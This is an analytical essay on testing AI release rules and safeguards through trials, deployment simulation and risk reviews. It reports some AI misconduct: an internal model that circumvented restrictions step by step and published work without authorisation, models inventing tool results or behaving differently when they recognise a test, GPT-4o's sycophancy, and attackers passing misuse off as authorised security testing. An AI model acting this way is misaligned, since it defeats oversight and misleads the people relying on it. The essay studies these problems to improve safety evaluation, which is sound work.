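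They can reveal very little about misuse. If one account in 10,000 belonged to someone who would attempt a serious attack, 20 accounts picked at random from the public would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of including such a person, and OpenAI's vetting must have lowered that chance further. OpenAI tested for misuse in other ways, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to defeat the safeguards and hiring human specialists to try as well.

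OpenAI could have learned more about the drawbacks of its safeguards by giving half of the partners a stricter setting than the others. It also did not name a result that would postpone the wider release, which it already expected within weeks. It objected to the government's request becoming normal practice, arguing that such limits keep the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The preview provided no test of that claim, because nobody measured what excluded defenders would have done with the model during those two weeks.

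### A failure that testing had missed

The best evidence for iterative deployment in 2026 came from a model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had trained it to work alone on difficult problems for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported on 20 July that a limited number of staff had used the model under monitoring and seen it do things that no test had led them to expect. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one sometimes kept trying until it found a way around. In one case it did so through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

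OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can interrupt it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

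Limited use of the model revealed a kind of failure that the existing tests could not, before OpenAI gave it to more people. The damage was small because the model had few users and OpenAI could switch it off. But some of the damage reached outside the company, because one of the unauthorised actions put the model's work on a public website, where outsiders saw and used it.

The replay is also one of the year's better comparisons, because it tested new safeguards on situations where the model had failed before. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, so a good result was likely. The model also behaves partly at random, so it might have avoided some of the unwanted actions the second time even without new safeguards. Running each situation many times with both the old and the new safeguards would have accounted for this randomness. Adding the new safeguards one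 at a time would have shown which ones prevented the unwanted actions.

The quiet weeks after access resumed are weaker evidence. OpenAI had paused the model after a bad run, so Lee's warning about regression to the mean applies here too. Staff who had heard about the failures may also have supervised the model more carefully.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic deliberately routed almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic and did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

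Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the guidelines that define what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The new version took effect on 7 August. In testing, it reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results, and it could help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, because these subjects are important in drug research but could also help someone make a weapon.

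Anthropic began with the strict version of the rule and loosened it later, which is the order recommended earlier for risky rules. However, it did not loosen the rule for a small group first, and it did not learn from the change how people would respond to a looser rule. It already knew at launch that most of the blocked questions were harmless, but it lacked a classifier that could pick them out.

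Fallbacks may become less frequent because the classifier has become more accurate or because its maker has accepted more misses. Anthropic's description suggests that it did some of both. The 85 per cent figure cannot show how much each contributed, because it measures how often the classifier fires, not how often it should fire.

If the old classifier sent 1,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model and the new one sent 150, Fable 5 would now answer the other 850. The change would be a pure gain if all 850 were harmless, but the reduction would still be 85 per cent if two came from somebody developing a weapon. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate.

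Keeping the old classifier on a small random sample of accounts would have shown how the change affected patients, students and doctors. Comparing July with August is a poor substitute because Anthropic had meanwhile replaced Opus 4.8, the weaker model that handles fallbacks, with the newer Opus 5. Users may have become happier partly because the fallback answers had improved.

### Wider access in the autumn

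On 21 August Anthropic introduced a different kind of release rule, in which customers receive the results of a model's work but cannot give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch, an alert or a list of flaws. Anthropic reasons that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. It could easily test part of this claim by giving some qualified organisations direct access and others only the results, then checking whether both groups repair their software equally well.

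The September release changed several rules at once. Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for flaws in software but not to develop ways to exploit them, and users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of that reduction came from allowing work that Anthropic had previously chosen to block, rather than from a more accurate classifier.

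Strict safeguards had already put off some users, an effect the fallback rate does not measure. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic would find it hard to tell from its sales whether the looser safeguards won such users back, because the same release also brought a more capable model, offered some customers more privacy and cut the typical cost of use by about a quarter.

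Access to the less restricted models has since become more systematic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest pair on 9 November, again one model released under two rules. Organisations can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants by September.

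The most detailed results from any of these trusted-access programmes still date from May, and they cover only organisations that had access. A formal application process could provide a comparison group. If more organisations qualify than Anthropic can admit at once, it could compare admitted organisations' progress in repairing software or developing medicines with that of qualified applicants still on the waiting list.

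## Whether opaque models allow testable predictions

An active manager needs at least two accounts of the system that predict different results under different rules, as the two fishery biologists had. It is less clear that anyone can produce such accounts of a frontier model. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers fixed in training. Nobody can work out from these numbers how often the model will mislead users next month, or how it will answer an attacker whose request gets past a classifier. A developer's hypotheses may therefore be wrong. They may also omit the behaviour that matters most, as OpenAI's tests did before staff began using the internal model that worked around restrictions.

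Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies also do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. A company could change that by writing its predictions down. The models' opacity is a harder problem because it could make those predictions worthless.

### Fish stocks are opaque too

Fishery managers predict a stock's surplus without seeing the whole stock or studying the physiology of individual fish. The two numbers in the simple model described earlier, r and K, explain almost nothing about why a particular fish lives or dies, but managers can still test the model's predictions. Likewise, a developer can forecast how often an AI model will do something without knowing why.

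The comparison fails in two respects. A model may in effect recognise a safety test and behave differently until it is over, whereas fish do not respond to a survey in this way. AI models are also replaced quickly, while a fish stock remains the same species from year to year. OpenAI released four models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, and they differed considerably. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of its tools, such as web search, about three times as often as GPT-5.2. American biologists could spend 24 years comparing models of the same species, the mallard, but a developer's findings may soon concern an AI model that few people still use.

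### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to forecast such changes before release with a method called Deployment Simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, delete everything after each message, and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 several questions about a tax form and then asked it to check a figure online, GPT-5.4 receives the conversation up to that request, including GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and responds to the request.

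An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the familiar kinds. If 20 of every 100,000 replies contain harassment, OpenAI forecasts the same rate for the new model. After release, it runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the result with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the four launches, with names and other identifying details removed. The graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour, eleven of which were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not. The main forecasts covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool and the service through which other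 companies build products on its models, so they provide little evidence about misbehaviour there.

For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before the launch. It later made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, the day before it looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made all its final forecasts without seeing the results, but not all of them before release. It made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

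### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation's best result was in predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Across three launches, 13 of the harmful-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation gave the right direction for 12 of them, or 92 per cent. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right for seven. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where it had recorded no failures by any of the models and so could not predict a direction. When the team included the other categories that had changed this much, the simulation's accuracy was 84 per cent.

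The size of a change was harder to forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

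| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting facts as true despite signs of doubt in its reasoning | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21.

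To find the source of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but they have little control over how people change their questions when a better model arrives.

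The simulation had mixed results against simpler forecasts. For GPT-5.4, it beat the crudest one, which assumes that the new model will behave exactly like the old one, in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about large changes, but a developer does not know before launch which rates will change a lot, so it cannot rely on the simulation only for those.

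The simulation did better than a forecast based on the usual difficult prompts in six of nine categories. The team does not count this as a confirmed prediction because it corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the prompt-based forecast look better, which is a reason to trust the team's account.

A release experiment can work with less accurate forecasts than these tests required, because it compares one rule with another. Suppose a developer predicts 20 bad replies per 100,000 under a loose rule and 10 under a strict one, and the true figures are 30 and 15. Both true figures are 50% higher than predicted, but the developer has correctly predicted that the strict rule halves the rate. Errors cancel out in the comparison if they affect both rules alike, but not if the simulation is less realistic under one rule, for example because that rule gives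 the model more tools.

Tool use poses a separate difficulty. A model working on a programming task may read and change files hundreds of times, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. The OpenAI team instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce, after the team gave the imitator a copy of the original code, records of past tool responses and other aids.

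Outsiders can also make such forecasts, though less accurately. When the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A regulator could therefore roughly check a company's predictions without seeing its customers' conversations.

None of this helps much with rare, severe failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Simulating more conversations would not help if the failure depends on an ability that older models lacked, because few people would have asked those models to use it.

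### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them and then misbehave in use. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the exchange as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
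| The model's written reasoning mentions being tested for its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | Up to 27% |
| The written reasoning considers how someone is overseeing or judging it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The figures on the first line show only that GPT-5.2 can spot a test when asked to, not that it behaves differently as a result, so they are less alarming than they look. Spotting a test is often easy, because many read like exam questions or ask for a file called solution.py. The other two measures come closer to measuring a change in behavior. The highest rates on both came from tests designed to provoke deception or cheating, and the graders judged that thoughts about being tested influenced the model's decisions far more often there than in real or simulated use.

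Models have less reason to suspect a test in a release experiment than in a laboratory. People under either version of a rule are having ordinary conversations, so the model has little reason to treat them as tests, provided that the developer does not mention the trial in the model's instructions. A model that rarely mentions being tested in its written reasoning may still recognise a test without writing this down.

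### Whether the tests would reveal a higher risk

Anthropic published two reports in 2026 on the risk of catastrophic harm, which is harder to judge than how often its models make up facts. This includes harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in the second report. The commentary also describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological requests, which the company did not notice at the time. A developer can evidently be mistaken about which rule was in force, and any prediction about the rule's effects would then be wrong from the start.

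Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several reasons why its conclusions about misalignment may be wrong. Evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as the models grow.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the case on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models, and judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

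The formula used earlier for the treated lake shows how much this matters. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and 95 per cent of safe models pass the tests. If 80 per cent of dangerous models also pass, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8.6 per cent. If only 10 per cent of dangerous models pass, it lowers the chance to about 1.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many dangerous models would pass the real tests.

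The review was light. METR's staff relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions. METR had already expressed doubts in March, when it agreed that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests (METR, 2026). It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

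That is a reasonable use of evidence from release, but a few weeks without incidents are weak evidence about rare failures or about a later, more capable model. If limited ability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, that reason weakens as models become more capable.

### Two hypotheses about a safeguard

A developer can test many useful hypotheses about release rules without knowing a model's hidden aims. Suppose security engineers ask a model for help with 1,000 software flaws a month. A strict classifier blocks their requests about 300 of the flaws, and a loose one blocks requests about 50. A weaker fallback model answers the blocked requests. When the stronger model answers, engineers repair 80 per cent of the flaws. The developer has two hypotheses about the blocked requests. Either engineers use the fallback's answers and repair 70 per cent of those flaws, or most engineers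 give up and only 20 per cent are repaired.

| Rule | Repairs if engineers make do | Repairs if most give up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 770 | 620 |
| Loose | 795 | 770 |

Loosening the rule would add 25 repairs a month under one account and 150 under the other. The developer could decide in advance to keep the strict rule unless loosening it adds at least 80 a month.

The developer cannot tell which account is right by watching one rule. Under the loose rule, the two accounts predict nearly the same number of repairs. Under the strict rule their predictions differ clearly, but that separates them only if the developer is sure of the 80 per cent figure. A count of 620 would also fit the view that engineers make do with the fallback, if they repair only about 64 per cent of flaws with the stronger model and seven-eighths as many with the fallback. Loosening the rule would then raise repairs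 to about 640, not 770. Running both rules at once would show which account is right.

The developer can run old requests through each classifier to estimate how often it will block new ones, much as in Deployment Simulation. But replaying old conversations cannot show how an engineer would have responded to a block that did not occur, so the developer has to apply the two rules to real users to find out.

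The result might also fit neither account. If engineers repaired only 500 flaws under the loose rule, the developer would know that it had left something out. Perhaps the stronger model's repairs were introducing new faults that took time to undo. All four mallard models once failed in a similar way. Written predictions expose some gaps in a manager's list of hypotheses, but a gap stays hidden if a mistaken account happens to predict the right number.

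### Which hypotheses an experiment can test

A model's opacity does little to stop developers from testing hypotheses about frequent, recorded events, such as how often a safeguard interrupts programmers or whether people return after a block. Hypotheses about people's reactions may be the most useful because they can stay true after the developer replaces the model. An engineer who gives up after two interruptions will probably do the same with the next model, although this could change if the fallback model becomes good enough.

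Dishonesty is harder to test. Graders can recognise some kinds only by comparing a model's answer with its written reasoning, such as when the model states a fact firmly after expressing doubt about it in its reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to conceal their intentions. The measured rate of dishonesty might then fall even if the true rate had not changed.

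Some hypotheses make the same predictions about everything a developer could safely observe. An AI model may behave well because its training worked, or only because it is not yet able to gain much by misbehaving. Both explanations predict no incidents under any rule a prudent developer would try, just as the two biologists' models made the same predictions under the steady quota. The fishery manager could distinguish between those models by giving up some catch. To distinguish between the two explanations by experiment, a developer would have to give a much more capable version of the AI model enough freedom to do serious harm.

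## Attributing an outcome to a release rule

A developer that has written down what it expects from two versions of a rule still has to show that the rule caused any difference in outcomes. Assigning the versions at random helps a great deal, because it makes the groups alike on average at the start. But people can still move between the groups, serious harms may be too rare to compare, and the developer may be measuring the wrong outcome.

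### Accounts, organisations, countries and models

An experimental unit is the thing to which the developer assigns one version of a rule, and an arm is a group of units under the same version. A spillover occurs when one unit's rule affects outcomes in another. For example, if fishery managers close half of a fishing ground, fish that grow up in the closed half swim into the open half, where boats catch them. Catches in the open half then improve because of the closure, so comparing the two halves understates its benefit.

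Attackers also move between arms. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 would-be attackers succeed at the first attempt under the strict classifier and 30 under the loose one. Suppose each arm has 100 such people, and half of the 90 blocked in the strict arm borrow or buy an account in the loose arm and try once more. About 14 of them succeed, so the developer counts 10 attacks in the strict arm and 44 in the loose arm. It concludes that the loose rule allows 34 more attacks per 100 attackers, when the true difference between giving everyone the loose rule and giving everyone the strict one is 20.

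Blocked attackers can also switch to another company's model or to an open model, one with published weights. If all of them did so and succeeded there, the strict rule would prevent no attacks, yet the developer would still record 10 against 30. Switching successfully is plausible for routine work. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which the open Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with two leading American models released one or two months earlier. It was worse at discovering and exploiting flaws, so a strict rule may still hinder the most difficult attacks.

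Both of these spillovers make the strict rule look more effective than it is. Counting victims can produce the opposite error. Someone with an account under the loose rule may attack organisations in either arm, so a developer that compares attack rates on organisations between the arms may find no difference, however dangerous the loose rule is. Benefits also spill over. When one organisation uses a strong model to repair a widely used piece of free software, organisations without the model become safer too, so the comparison understates the value of access.

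Larger units leak less, but there are fewer of them. The numbers below are rough guesses for a large developer.

| Unit | How many | Main spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Millions | One person opens, borrows or buys several accounts |
| Organisation | Thousands | Staff use personal accounts, and firms share software |
| Country | Dozens | Attackers connect through another country |
| Whole model | A few | Users switch models |

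A developer can measure some of the leakage by varying the share of accounts under the loose rule, say 5 per cent in some countries and 50 per cent in others. If nobody moves between arms, attacks per loose account should be about the same everywhere. If blocked attackers seek out loose accounts, the rate will be higher where those accounts are scarce. In that case, a trial on 5 per cent of accounts carries much more than 5 per cent of the risk. The method fails if attackers can easily pretend to be in another country, and it cannot detect attackers who switch to another company's model.

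### Rare events need very large trials

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of accounts that have some harmful event under the two rules. When both are small, the number of accounts needed in each arm is about

n = 7.84(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from two conventional standards, a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. This means the test wrongly reports a difference 5 per cent of the time if the rules are equally good, and detects the difference 80 per cent of the time if the true rates are p₁ and p₂.

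| Rate under one rule | Rate under the other | Accounts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per 100 | 4 per 100 | 7,000 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 5 per 100,000 | 470,000 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 9 per 100,000 | 15 million |
| 1 per million | 0.5 per million | 47 million |

The first line could describe harmless users who run into a safeguard, and even a small company could run that trial. The last line could describe serious attacks. Its two arms of 47 million users each would have taken up nearly a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put at 500 million.

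To detect that one rule halves the rate of harmful events, a trial has to run until its two arms together have produced about 70 of them. A developer might accept that for nuisance or minor fraud, but nobody should run a trial to that point if the events are attacks on hospitals.

Assigning whole organisations to each arm, to limit spillovers, requires an even larger trial. Accounts in the same organisation resemble one another, because their users do similar work under the same security team, so each additional account provides less new information. The required number of accounts grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of accounts in each organisation and r is the correlation between them. With 1,000 accounts per organisation and a correlation of only 0.01, this factor is about 11. The trial that needed 470,000 accounts per arm now needs about 5.2 million per arm, or about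 5,200 organisations.

A trial can record no harmful events even when the true rate of harm is above zero. If a harm strikes each unit independently with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n units is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a trial with no events is still compatible with any rate up to roughly that level. If 100,000 accounts produce no attacks, the true rate could still be 3 per 100,000, or 15,000 attacks among 500 million users. For OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 with 20 partners, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5 per cent gives a limit of about 14 per cent, even if the partners had been a random sample of users.

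One way around the problem is to count something more common that usually comes before the harm, such as attempts to get past a safeguard. But the number of attempts may change without a matching change in harm. Of 1,000 attempts a month, for example, 990 might come from curious people and 10 from serious attackers. A stricter rule that discouraged half of the curious people and none of the attackers would cut attempts by almost 50 per cent without preventing an attack.

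Another option is to abandon the conventional standards, as the decision tables earlier did. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a strict rule halves attacks or makes no difference. It runs a trial with two equal arms and sees 20 attacks, 6 of them under the strict rule. This result would be inconclusive by an ordinary significance test, but by Bayes' theorem it raises the probability that the rule halves attacks from 50 to 83 per cent, which may be enough to settle a close decision. The developer should decide before the trial how sure it needs to be, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a level that the result meets.

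### When the effect depends on the date

A comparison group protects against events that affect both arms equally. If a new method of attack adds five incidents to each arm, the difference stays the same. But if the event affects one arm more than the other, the effect of the rule depends on when the trial took place, which Walters and Holling call a time-treatment interaction. They warn that adding more units to both arms does not help, because all of them still start on the same date. Defenders of Canada's salmon hatcheries made this kind of argument when they blamed a warm ocean.

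Suppose a developer loosens a safeguard for one group of accounts in January and keeps the strict version for another. The loose group has 2 more incidents per 100,000 accounts than the strict group in January and February, 6 more in March and April, and 10 more in May and June. These results fit two explanations. Attackers may have needed time to discover what the loose accounts could do, in which case the gap would grow in the same way for any group given the loose rule. Or better attack software that works only against the loose safeguard may have come out in the spring.

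In a staircase design, the developer starts different groups at different times. The two explanations then predict different results for May and June:

| Loose rule began in | Extra incidents if attackers learn slowly | Extra incidents if new software is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 10 |
| March | 6 | 10 |
| May | 2 | 10 |

The answer affects what the developer does next. If attackers are learning, it can expect the later groups to get worse. If software is responsible, it can try to block that software.

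Walters and Holling admit that a staircase needs far more units than most field researchers could include. An AI developer has more units to work with, but not an unlimited number. Three starting dates and a strict group would require four groups of 470,000 accounts each, or nearly 1.9 million in total. The design is probably infeasible for a rule that the developer can assign only to whole countries.

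### Models that change before the trial ends

The developer also has limited time to study a rule's effects because it keeps replacing the model. A trial by the research group Active Site, reported in February 2026, shows what careful work requires. In the summer of 2025, the group recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned some to use AI models and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted basic laboratory tasks like those involved in rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

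AI models had recently begun to outscore biologists on written tests. In the laboratory, they seemed to help beginners with individual steps but did not significantly change how many completed all three core tasks. This surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk. A developer that relied only on the written tests would have overestimated how much its model helped beginners.

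The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. During it, AI companies released four new frontier models, so its result applies only to mid-2025. Even for that date the estimate may have been low, because 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, though doing so might have helped them find their mistakes, and because people tend to get better at using a tool with practice.

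The group was also small for ruling out a modest effect. If 5 per cent of novices could finish the tasks unaided, a trial with about 76 people in each arm would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent. It would need more than 400 in each arm to detect a rise to 10 per cent reliably.

Economists have the same difficulty with randomised controlled trials (RCTs) of AI in schools and workplaces. *AI RCTs Are Booming*, from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, examined the planned dates of 741 studies and found that the average study was due to last 11.3 months, long enough for developers to release more than three generations of models. CGD also points out that people in the comparison group may start using AI on their own. In a trial of release rules, users under the strict version might switch to a rival's newer model, and the developer would see that their complaints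 had stopped but not why.

One of the Active Site trial's organisers recommends running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using them to check the quick tests that developers run on every new model. The recommendation applies only where a developer can still tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, which rules out models with published weights.

For a trial on its own service, a developer can replace the model in both arms on the same day. The overall rate of incidents may jump, but the arms remain comparable before and after the change. If the gap between them is similar under both models, the developer has some evidence that the result will hold after the next replacement. If the gap changes, the developer has found another time-treatment interaction and should be wary of applying the old result to the new model. Keeping the old model in both arms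 would be simpler, but customers would be unlikely to stay with it for long.

### When the rule changes what the developer sees

Developers often use a safeguard classifier both to block dangerous requests and to count them from its alerts. Loosening the classifier therefore changes the measurement along with the rule. Suppose that, out of 100 dangerous requests, a strict classifier blocks and reports 90 and a looser one 70. After the switch to the looser one, alerts would fall by more than a fifth, and a manager who judged misuse by alerts would think it had fallen too. In fact, the number of dangerous requests getting through would have tripled from 10 to 30.

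The remedy is to run the same monitor on both arms and keep it separate from the classifier that does the blocking. Staff should also review some exchanges that the monitor did not flag. They can review more of the ones that look suspicious and correct for this in the totals. A purely random sample would find too few dangerous requests, because if 100 in a million are dangerous, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one.

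Even an identical monitor may miss more misuse in the strict arm, because people who keep getting blocked learn to phrase their requests innocently. Anthropic expects that as more attackers use AI for similar techniques, the most dangerous ones will stand out less by what they ask than by the software they build around the model. A developer may see only part of what that software does.

OpenAI has made a similar and serious mistake, although it involved a change to a model's behaviour rather than to a release rule. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed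 with sycophancy*, 2025).

The A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. People often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could score better on these measures. OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the update's training signals, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. Testing with ten times as many users would have made the estimates more precise but would not have removed this bias.

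Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had favourable numbers but no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the sycophancy clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

A change that large was noticeable without a comparison group. A smaller change might have lasted much longer, particularly if the harm built up slowly. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

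OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The equivalent for a trial of release rules is to list the possible harms beforehand, choose a measure for each, and name someone who can stop the trial on judgement alone. OpenAI concedes that its tests will not catch everything, and a list of harms may also miss some, since one drawn up in 2024 might well have left out sycophancy.

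The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. Release rules may interact in the same way. Loosening a classifier or raising a usage limit may be safe on its own, but doing both could give an attacker thousands of attempts to get past the weaker classifier. A developer can test for this by randomly assigning accounts to all four combinations of classifier and limit. To detect the extra effect of combining the changes as reliably as a separate effect of the same size, the developer needs about four times as many accounts.

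### The attacks of autumn 2026

All of these problems arise at once when someone tries to measure the effects of release rules outside a company's records. Cyberattacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). In Japan, companies reported 830 breaches in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

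Also in September, Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity safeguards. Much else changed at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison would make the new rule appear responsible even if something else was the cause. The table lists the main possible causes and what investigators should find if each was important.

| Possible cause | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Looser safeguards on a developer's service | Attackers' requests that the old safeguards would have blocked |
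| Better open models | Attacks run from models on the attackers' own or rented computers |
| Resold access | Many unrelated attackers behind the same developer account |
| New attack software | A rise that follows the software's spread, whichever model it uses |
| More known flaws | Frequent use of recently disclosed weaknesses |
| More detection and reporting | Reports rising faster than actual damage |

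Even the timing is hard to establish. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. Victims may discover an attack long after it happens, and officials need more time to see a pattern. An analyst who compared August with September in early October might have found no rise.

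Japan's figures are also hard to interpret. *Double Trouble* (2026) notes that the country's privacy regulator had never published preliminary statistics of this kind. The statistics count reports, and one attack on a shared service can generate many. On 13 November, an attack on a single Japanese provider led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If every company reported separately, that attack would add more reports than the regulator had received from April to mid-October. This is an extreme case of the correlation problem. The rise may still be real, since attackers may be choosing shared providers because one success reaches so many victims.

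Much of the evidence suggests causes other than release rules for the rise in attacks. The NCSC attributes the attacks largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other companies' models. The most prominent program is ARTEX, which directs AI agents through a break-in and works with whichever model its operator chooses. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that the people who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions relied mainly on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. New flaws also seem to explain little of the rise, because the NCSC found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses.

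However, there is evidence that safeguards on a developer's own service can matter to real attackers. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, describes four groups that attacked organisations between May and August. They largely used Anthropic's Claude models, often by passing the work off as authorised security testing. But these attacks came before September, so they cannot show the effect of the looser safeguards.

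The known cases also may not represent the rest. Researchers could study all four groups because the groups had left their systems open on the internet. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) likewise draws on what its researchers saw inside the control panels of ARTEX operators. More careful attackers may prefer different models, and nobody knows which way their choices differ.

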